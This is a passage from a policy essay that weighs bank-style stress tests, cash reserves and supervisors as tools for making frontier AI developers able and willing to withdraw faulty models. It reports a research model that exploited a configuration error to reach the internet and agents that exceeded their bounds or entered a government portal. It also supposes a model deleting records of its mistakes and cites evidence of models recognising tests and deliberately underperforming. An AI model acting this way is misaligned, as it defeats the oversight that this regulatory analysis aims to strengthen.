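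The repair may also depend on the model that needs repairing. Engineers use their company's best model to write code, search logs and design tests, and OpenAI expects models soon to do most of its security work, "including defending against other models." If the faulty model deletes records of its mistakes, nobody should trust it to search the logs. Suppose the 13-week repair assumes that engineers work at twice their unaided speed with the faulty model's help. The repair would take 26 weeks without any model, or just over 17 with an older model that makes them one and a half times as fast. The developer should include in its repair plan the time needed without the faulty model, and should try out part of the plan without it.

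### Paying for 13 weeks without the model

The developer earns 800 million dollars a week, which just covers its fixed costs, meaning costs such as salaries, rent and long contracts for computing power that it can't cut quickly. The faulty model brings in 40% of the revenue, or 320 million a week. If the developer withdraws it for 13 weeks and the fallback earns nothing, the shortfall is:

13 × 320 million = 4.16 billion

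The developer has 3 billion in free cash (cash it hasn't promised to anyone). The cash runs out early in the tenth week, and the developer fails the test by 1.16 billion.

The developer could pass the test in several ways. It could raise 1.16 billion from investors, which would be easiest before anything goes wrong. It could cut its costs by 89 million a week, about 11%, as soon as the model is gone, perhaps through contracts for computing power that allow this. Its existing cash would be enough if the model brought in less than 29% of total revenue, or if customers who moved to the fallback kept paying at least 28% of what they paid before. The fallback is probably the best option because it also protects customers.

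The estimate is optimistic in two respects. If the repair takes 17.3 weeks because engineers can't use the faulty model, the cost rises to 5.5 billion and the shortfall more than doubles. The estimate also leaves out losses after the repair. By then, a quarter of the customers may have switched to the rival for good, which would cost the developer another 80 million a week, or just over a billion in the next 13 weeks.

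The nearest bank rule deals with cash instead of capital. The Basel Committee's liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover its expected net cash outflows during 30 days of severe stress. The bank may use this stock when the stress arrives, just as it may use a capital buffer.

If regulators applied the same rule to the developer, it would look safe, because its 3 billion in cash is more than twice the 1.37 billion it would lose in 30 days without the model. Over 13 weeks, the same cash would cover only 72% of the loss. Thirty days is a sensible period for a bank, since it gives managers and supervisors time to find a solution and the central bank can lend in the meantime. The right period for a developer depends on how long the repair takes, and there is no natural limit on how long it takes to repair a fault that nobody understands. Thirteen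 weeks is only an assumption, and regulators would have to revise it as they learned how long real repairs take.

A more important difference is that a bank has to pay depositors who want their money back, whereas the developer can avoid the entire 4.16 billion by leaving the model on sale.

### Ability and willingness

Suppose the faulty model has a 10% chance of causing 60 billion dollars of harm during the 13 weeks. The expected harm is 6 billion, so withdrawing the model at a cost of 4.16 billion would be worthwhile for society. But a company worth 20 billion can lose at most 20 billion, so its own expected loss from leaving the model on sale is 2 billion, and a developer that cared only about money would keep selling it.

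Raising the missing 1.16 billion hardly changes this comparison unless the company would otherwise go bankrupt. In that case, it cuts the cost of withdrawal from 20 billion to 4.16 billion, which is a good reason to require the cash but still leaves the cost above 2 billion. Insurance that paid for most of the lost sales could reverse the result. So could a reserve that the developer may spend only on corrections, since money it can't use for anything else is a smaller sacrifice.

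A drill is a fairly good test of whether a developer can withdraw a model, but a poor test of whether it would. Participants know that the model will be back by the evening, so a manager who would argue for a week over a decision costing 4 billion dollars has no reason to object. Making the drill cost real money would help only a little. If the developer withdrew its best-selling model from 1% of customers for a week, it would lose about 3.2 million dollars, roughly a thousandth of what the real decision would cost.

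A developer's past decisions are better evidence. A regulator could ask for a record of every serious alert in the past year, including when it arrived, who decided how to respond, what the decision cost and whether anyone senior overruled the safety staff. If a developer has had many alerts and has never lost a sale over any of them, the regulator should ask why. The regulator could also require a written rule that the model is withdrawn automatically after a serious alert unless a named manager signs a statement of reasons. A manager might still lack the courage to withdraw the model, but would be responsible for leaving it on sale.

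### Pauses and promises in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. The August pause happened because of the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be at the Critical level. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August but continued smaller runs.

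OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no amount. It probably reduced the cost by moving most of the chips it took from Astra to its other models instead of leaving them idle. No law seems to have forced the company to stop. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

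The September pause came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted the large run. A research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This time, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed them on 1 October, 11 days later. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found routes to the live internet and previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed.

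The pause halted OpenAI's most advanced research for 11 days, and again no outside body seems to have ordered it. After the August repair, OpenAI had judged its strengthened systems safe enough for its largest run, but within a month another model had got out. A correction stress test that ended when the faulty model was off would miss this kind of failure, so the regulator should attack the repaired system before accepting the repair. METR and Redwood told OpenAI about the weaknesses they found, and OpenAI reported that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

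Late in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales it had expected but took nothing away from existing customers. As with the pauses, it appears to have made the decision itself.

These three decisions show a real willingness to bear costs. But the August pause came after an attack on another company had become public, so there was outside pressure to act. All three decisions concerned training, internal use or an unreleased OpenAI model. The one clear case in 2026 of a developer withdrawing a leading model that customers were paying for was Anthropic's Fable 5, which it withdrew under orders. No frontier developer is yet known to have chosen to withdraw its best-selling model for months.

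Written promises are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's scaling policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, without any incident prompting the change. The company's argument, which Axios quotes in part, was about a developer pausing while others go ahead. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

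Changing the policy cost Anthropic nothing and spared it a possibly enormous expense later. Nobody outside the company could have made it keep the promise, since it had written the policy for itself. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, because a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But the exception covers exactly the situation that the commercial shock in a stress test describes, in which a rival has launched something better and stopping is most expensive. A regulator that had relied on the old policy as proof that Anthropic was willing to stop would have been wrong by the end of February.

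Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although it had not promised to. Its conduct in November was therefore more cautious than its policy required, and a policy may be a poor guide to whether a company will act more or less cautiously than it promised.

### Existing duties that come close

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from training a very large model until they could shut it down completely. The governor vetoed the bill. A draft of its successor, SB 53, would have required large developers only to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of their models that they owned and controlled.

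SB 53, as enacted in 2025, dropped that disclosure. Developers must describe in their published safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they need not mention shutdown. They normally have 15 days to report such an incident to the state. The public can therefore learn that a company has a plan, but neither the public nor the state learns whether it works.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. This is closer to a power to correct models than the American export order is. It would be of limited use against a fault inside a research cluster, and the Commission would learn how quickly a provider could comply only after giving the order. A drill would give it an estimate beforehand.

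Companies' own exercises are the closest existing thing to a drill. OpenAI tested whether its research systems could contain a model by having AI agents attack them. It also says it improved its shutdown systems before resuming in October. A regulator could build on such work by choosing the date and the fault, timing the response, and testing how the developer handles the commercial consequences of a correction, which the developer has little reason to examine in front of outsiders.

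### Objections

A strong objection to scheduled drills is that a developer can perform well for one day, with its best engineers on duty and a lawyer beside the person who gives the order. The regulator can reduce this problem by drawing the date at random from a period of several months and taking times from computer logs instead of interviews. It can also treat each real incident as an unannounced test. After the Fable 5 order, for instance, a regulator could have collected the log of every step between 5:21 and 9:59 pm. Even a staged drill has some value, because a company without a fallback model can't create one on the day of the drill.

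Developers might also prepare for the test if they know it in advance, as some banks did with their short-term hedges. But much of the preparation for a correction drill is what the regulator wants, because a developer that keeps an older model running and authorizes an engineer to switch off the newest one is also better prepared for a real fault. The regulator could therefore publish the pass marks and the kinds of evidence it will collect, but keep the fault and the date secret. If it used the same fault every year, developers would learn to detect that one and might neglect the rest.

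The financial part of the test is easier to manipulate, because a developer could borrow 1.16 billion the week before the cash forecast and repay it the week after. Averaging free cash over the previous quarter would largely prevent this.

Some companies would object that the test exposes their secrets. Evaluators would learn how the monitoring works and where it fails, which would help a criminal, a rival, or a future model if the information ended up in its training data. That is a reason to publish only whether the firm passed, the three times, and the size of any cash shortfall. METR and Redwood's review is a partial precedent, since OpenAI reported fixing the weaknesses in its production safeguards and the evaluators still published some of their findings. Even a published time could help an attacker, who would know how long he had before anyone switched off the model. The regulator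 could publish ranges, such as "under 12 hours," and give exact figures only to the company.

Cash shortfalls are also sensitive because some customers and investors may leave at once if they learn that a developer would run out of money in the tenth week. Without a public backstop like the one in 2009, the regulator might have to give a company its six months to raise money before publishing the shortfall, although investors could fairly complain that bad news had been kept from them.

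A test that rewards only speed could also teach companies to withdraw models too readily. Hospitals and software firms are worse off each time a model is withdrawn, and OpenAI already warns that its monitors will sometimes stop legitimate work. Some rounds of the drill should therefore contain no fault, or one that a small restriction would fix, and the regulator should count an unnecessary withdrawal against the company. In the example, switching off the model's ability to change files might protect customers for a fraction of the 320 million a week, if the developer can confirm within 12 hours that the restriction works.

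## Where the comparison with banks fails

Much of the case for these instruments is an argument from analogy. Capital rules and stress tests appear to have made banks safer. AI developers, like banks, can leave other people to bear their losses, so similar rules should make developers safer too. But the rules work for banks partly because of six things that are true of banking:

1. The harm is a sum of money, which capital can absorb.
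2. Past losses let regulators estimate risk.
3. Outsiders can audit what a bank holds, because its books have to balance.
4. If a bank fails anyway, the state can lend it money or close it in an orderly way.
5. The thing under test does not react to the test.
6. The supervisor has legal power, data and independence.

These six premises are only imperfectly true of banks and less true of AI developers, but not every instrument depends on all of them.

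### Harm that money cannot repair

Capital can absorb the loss on a loan, but it can't reverse a death or an epidemic. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that if developers' own warnings are right, regulators must plan for irreversible harm that money mostly can't compensate. Regulators would then have to act before a model's release, because courts would act too late.

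Bank capital doesn't compensate most victims of a banking crisis. Someone who loses a job in the recession gets nothing from the bank's shareholders, and capital helps that person only by making the bank less likely to fail. But banks hurt the public mainly by running out of money, so more capital directly reduces the danger. An AI developer can cause a disaster while solvent. Doubling its capital could reduce the risk of its model helping someone make a weapon only by giving the owners more to lose, and so a stronger reason to take care.

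Relying on correction is also riskier when harm is irreversible. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would do $30 billion of harm, and a three-month wait before release would reveal the fault but cost $1 billion. If the developer can stop the harm after a tenth of it has happened, the expected harm is $150 million (5% × $3 billion), so it is better to release the model and be ready to correct it. If nobody can stop the harm, the expected harm is $1.5 billion, so it is better to wait.

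Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy, and TechCentral points out that no authority can recall or pause it. The developer could then have a full safety reserve but no use for it.

However, the developer's own cost of correcting a model is still a sum of money. In the earlier example, withdrawing the best-selling model for 13 weeks cost $4.16 billion, which cash can absorb just as capital absorbs a bad loan. The comparison with banks therefore fits money set aside for correction better than money set aside for the victims of a catastrophe.

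### No record of the worst losses

If 250 of a bank's 10,000 similar borrowers default in a year, a regulator can estimate the default rate at 2.5%, give or take about 0.3 points. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe this way, because there hasn't been one.

Suppose six developers have each operated for five years without a catastrophe. If the true risk were 9.5% a year for each developer, there would be a 5% chance of such a record. By the usual statistical standard, then, those 30 developer-years are too few to rule out a risk of nearly 10% a year. To rule out a risk above 0.1% a year, the same six developers would need about 500 years without a catastrophe, and today's models would be out of use long before then.

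Insurers have the same difficulty. Thomas points out that private insurers cover an American nuclear site for $500 million, but a single commercial aircraft for $750 million to $2 billion. This is probably partly because aircraft crash often enough for insurers to learn from the record. Cyber insurers have plenty of claims, but Thomas says their data is proprietary, hard to interpret and soon out of date. After decades of failing to make their customers safer, they have recently succeeded, mostly by requiring old precautions such as installing software fixes promptly. He concludes that insurance can discourage the worst practices but is a poor way to find the best ones for a new technology.

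Near misses could partly fill the gap. *AI Round-Up* (2026), from the London law firm Fladgate, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which AI agents went beyond acceptable bounds. These records could show which safeguards fail most often and how quickly staff respond, but they provide little evidence about the worst outcomes. Even if 20,000 similar incidents had passed without a catastrophe, the same arithmetic could not rule out a rate of three catastrophes per 20,000 incidents.

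Regulators would also need to hear about incidents promptly. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics, but the prime minister did not disclose this until 23 September. The government later called the disclosure inadequate and, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), has accepted recommendations to consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time and to explore protections for companies that report near misses.

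Like AI regulators, bank supervisors have no good record of the worst events, since financial crises are rare and differ from one another, so they test banks against invented scenarios. The Federal Reserve can calculate whether a bank would survive 10% unemployment without knowing how likely that is. A regulator could likewise test whether a developer can withdraw a model within 12 hours without knowing how often models develop serious faults. Setting a risk weight or an insurance premium would be harder, because both depend on an estimate of how likely harm is.

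### What an auditor can count

A bank's capital equals its assets minus its debts, and many of those assets and debts also appear in someone else's books. If a bank reports a loan of 10 million dollars to a manufacturer, the manufacturer's accounts should show a debt of 10 million. If they show 7 million, an auditor knows that at least one of the two figures is wrong.

Mehta concedes that nothing similar exists for AI, because capability is not a fixed quantity that has to balance. His robustness score for Model X was 0.62, and no other company's accounts contain an entry that should match it.

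Computing power is easier to check. Nathan Barnard, who has studied bank stress tests as a guide for AI regulation, told the podcast host Aaron that governments could use computing power to control leading developers, because it is obvious when someone uses a large amount. If a developer reports renting 1,000 units but its suppliers' invoices add up to 1,150, the regulator knows that 150 are missing from the report. But the regulator can't tell from the invoices whether a particular job was safety research.

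Bank audits have limits too, because the books can balance even when the loans are worth less than the bank claims. This valuation problem is much larger for AI, and it affects safety shares and risk scores the most. A cash reserve avoids it, since ordinary auditors can verify that the money exists.

Mehta also writes that investors continually reprice a bank's risk, but no market does this for an AI developer. This has become less true since Anthropic listed its shares in November. But a share price reflects expected profit, so it can rise when a company takes a lucrative risk with other people's safety.

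### No lender of last resort

In 2009 the US government could publish the banks' shortfalls because it had the money to fill them. Mehta points out that central banks can flood the financial system with cash if buffers fail, but nobody could do anything equivalent once a misaligned AI system had spread. He concludes that the safeguards in place beforehand matter more for AI.

Suppose private safeguards fail in 5% of serious incidents and a public backstop contains nine out of ten of those failures, so that 0.5% of incidents end in disaster. Without the backstop, 5% would end in disaster, and private safeguards would have to fail a tenth as often to bring the rate back to 0.5%.

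Governments also have experience dealing with failing banks. When Credit Suisse was close to failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS over a weekend, with emergency loans from the central bank. A buyer can take over a failed bank's loans at a discount that covers the losses, but selling a dangerous AI model to another company does not make it less dangerous.

Shutting down a model can go wrong in basic ways. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it manually. Restoring a model can also be improvised. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, but TechCentral reports that the company restored access only two weeks later, after a negotiation with no rules, protocol or playbook.

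A public emergency service for AI could provide part of what is missing. In Mehta's plan, a government coordinator would receive reports from developers, outside researchers and government testers. It would pass them to standing groups of specialists in hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft of models. Each group would have steps ready, such as isolating a network or revoking access, and could take an extreme case to the US National Security Council. The service would be more like a fire brigade than a central bank, and it could help as long as there was still something to isolate or repair.

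In a small example from November, unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, and cryptographers formed an emergency review group, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so the group has time. The group might have very little time if a model were already using a practical attack.

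Customers of a faulty model could also switch to another company's model, much as depositors move to a healthier bank. But Mehta warns that a trick that gets around one developer's safeguards may also work on similar systems elsewhere. If so, the substitutes could fail at the same time, and customers would need an alternative without that weakness.

### Models that notice tests, and results that go out of date

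Loans cannot react to a stress test, although a bank's managers may, as some did by buying short-term hedges. Frontier models, by contrast, can recognize some tests and deliberately perform below their ability on them, according to evidence cited in Mehta's 2026 paper.

Passing a test is less informative if a model can behave differently during it. Suppose 20% of new models have a dangerous fault and a test catches 90% of them. Only 2.4% of the models that pass would be faulty. If half of the models the test would have caught don't show the fault during the test, it would catch only 45%, and about 12% of the models that pass would be faulty. A failure is still as informative, so a regulator should act quickly on one but be cautious about relaxing its rules after a pass.

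The timing and withdrawal parts of a correction stress test avoid most of this problem because they measure staff and computer systems. Staff react to tests too, but a regulator can partly deal with that by keeping the date secret.

AI also changes much faster than a bank's loan book, which leaves supervisors less time to exercise judgment, as Mehta notes. The Federal Reserve can test a bank in June and rely on the result for a year. If a regulator needs eight weeks to test a model and the developer updates it every six, every result will be for a model that customers no longer use.

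A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes, would give the regulator those eight weeks, but only for new models that the rule covers. The regulator could also test the company's correction procedures, which probably change more slowly than its models. The regulator would also have to keep its own rules up to date. Thomas explains that minor rule changes by the American brokers' regulator take effect on publication. For the next 60 days, the public can comment and the government can reverse the change. This is quick enough for updating an AI test, but it would also let a change that weakened the test take effect immediately. It would be safer to let only stricter rules take effect at once.

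### Copying what a rule does

Mehta responds to all of these differences by saying that he borrows the function of bank rules, not their form. Risk weights impose heavier requirements on riskier banking activities. An AI regulator can do the same through access controls and independent testing, even though it has no balance sheet to work from.

He also raises the strongest objection to his own plan. His measurements are estimates built on other estimates, AI may move too fast for supervisors, and the agency he would rely on is not inclined to enforce anything. Ratios and tiers could give false assurance by looking rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. He replies that his scores are a way to start measuring, and that pilot exercises would show whether they are any good.

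This answer is reasonable for requirements that are useful whatever the score means, such as a plan for switching off a model, but less convincing for the scores themselves. The exercises he describes would measure how fast people sort incoming reports, how long an intrusion lasts and how well companies disclose it. They would test the response to an incident, but not whether a model that scores 0.75 is safer than one that scores 0.62.

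To find out whether robustness scores predict incidents, a regulator would have to compare the scores with what happened later. Suppose ten models with low scores had 30 serious incidents over a year, and ten with high scores and similar use had 28. The score would be nearly useless for predicting those incidents, and the regulator should drop it. If the counts were 30 and 6, the score would be worth keeping. Until someone makes this comparison, publishing a single pass mark would encourage customers and company boards to trust it too much.

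### Who could supervise

Barnard argues that stress tests worked largely because central banks ran them. Central banks had technical experts, and enough independence from politicians and lobbyists to report bad news and act on it quickly. The agencies that tested Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and European banks before 2014 were weaker and missed serious problems. Barnard suggested to Aaron that an AI regulator could be modeled on central banks, but accepted that even this might fail if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly and uncontrollably.

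The comparison is suggestive, but central banks had other advantages. The Federal Reserve had public money behind it in 2009, and the European Central Bank checked banks' loans before running its stress tests. Though independent, the Federal Reserve still eased its rules in 2019 for banks as large as Silicon Valley Bank later became.

The United States may no longer be able to copy the bank model by creating an independent agency for AI. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, writes that the court decision in Trump v. Slaughter lets the president remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Any new AI agency would therefore be under political control, and he thinks independence would have to come from a private body.

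#### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US Commerce Department. It has the technical expertise, but Mehta notes that it cannot compel developers to report incidents or enforce rules on them. In 2025 the government shifted its focus towards standards and innovation, and it concentrates on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks, not on whether a developer would be willing to withdraw a popular model.

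Thomas would make part of CAISI into a supervisor with legal powers and leave the rest in the government's standards institute. He admits that the Commerce Department tends to favor industry. His plan would require Congress to pass a law, but MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that senators left for their pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have the standards institute write rules for dangerous systems and require continuous testing and independent audits. Ya Libnan reported that by early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

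#### An industry-funded regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Brokers must belong to FINRA and fund it. A government agency approves its rules, and it can fine members or ban them from the business.

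According to TechCentral, Hassabis's body would have a board with a majority of independent members and funding from the AI companies. Frontier developers would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, models would later have to pass them before being sold in the United States. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that Hassabis wants the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary.

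The version that developers were planning by September was weaker. OpenAI confirmed that it was working with rivals on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays an unconfirmed report that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Nobody had announced what enforcement powers the body would have.

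An AI safety body without compulsory membership and a government supervisor is not much like FINRA. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, says that international bodies such as the Basel Committee worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. He told reporters that a voluntary result is "only a suggestion, not a standard." The Basel Committee cannot punish banks, but national regulators that adopt its standards can.

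Developers could also capture a body they pay for. An AI body might have only a dozen members, each far more powerful within it than a typical broker is within FINRA. Thomas would therefore give independent members two or three more board seats than industry. He would also raise the money from companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer controlled the budget. The government agency could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one. These are good protections, but all of them would require a law.

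Some critics also argue that strict rules protect the largest companies. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. Fladgate reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" of developers' request for an exemption from competition law. Thomas answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so compliance costs would keep out few new companies. His argument is persuasive for a body that covers only frontier developers, but less so if its rules spread to businesses that adapt small models.

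#### Permanent supervisors inside developers

Evaluators who work inside a developer all year could see decisions as the staff make them instead of relying on a report written afterwards. The Federal Reserve assigns permanent teams to the largest American banks for the same reason. But supervisors in daily contact with a company may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there, and they still depend on its staff to show them where to look.

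Bank supervisors have a legal right to enter banks, but the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be there by invitation, and a developer could limit their access or ask them to leave. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or releases, but until it can, an evaluator who found that managers had ignored a serious alert might have little recourse except publicity. The White House accord would not fill this gap. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation. The accord promises outside auditors, but it matters who chooses and pays them. Before 2008, the issuers of mortgage securities paid the credit rating agencies that gave those securities high ratings.

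Australia is closest to a fourth model, a regulator with penalties. Its government announced in November that it would legislate for one, but Piper Alderman notes that the government published no draft law or starting date. Such a regulator could set conditions for selling AI models in Australia, but it would find it much harder to stop an American company from using a model that it kept internal.

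| Candidate in late 2026 | Legal power | Data | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cannot demand incident reports or enforce rules | What developers agree to share | Under the Commerce Department, and so the president |
| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | What members agree to share | Separate from the government, but the developers are creating it |
| Evaluators inside developers | None of their own | Potentially the best, but developers can restrict it | Depends on who pays and who can dismiss them |
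| Planned Australian regulator | "Significant penalties", once there is a law | Compulsory incident reports and independent evaluations | Not yet known |

The three American candidates could work together. The industry body could employ the evaluators inside each developer, at salaries that compete with the developers' own, and a stronger CAISI could overrule the body or act when it did not. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. An industry body would partly provide that independence, but somebody outside it must still be able to compel a developer that refuses to cooperate.

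### What each instrument needs

A safety share can operate without a loss record, although nobody can be sure the share is high enough. A correction stress test needs a backstop only so that the regulator can publish a cash shortfall without frightening away the developer's customers and investors. Bonds depend most on premises that fail for catastrophic harm, but they need less from the supervisor if the insurer can inspect developers itself. In the table, "yes" means the instrument needs the premise to be true.

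| Premise | Safety shares | Risk-based requirements | Bonds and insurance | Correction stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is a sum of money | No | Only for a fund that pays victims | Yes | No, only the cost of correction |
| Past losses let regulators estimate risk | No | Yes, to set the weights | Yes, to set the size and price | No, the regulator invents the fault |
| Outsiders can audit what the firm holds | Yes, including what counts as safety work | Yes, for every score | No, a third party holds or guarantees the money | Partly, for cash and computer logs |
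| A backstop and an orderly wind-down exist | No | No, but requirements must be stricter without them | Yes, for harm above the insured sum | Partly, to publish cash shortfalls |
| The thing under test does not react | No | Yes, for scores that come from tests | Partly, if the price depends on test scores | Partly, when evaluators use a faulty copy of the model |
| The supervisor has power, data and independence | Yes | Yes | Partly, to make cover compulsory and check the insurer | Yes |
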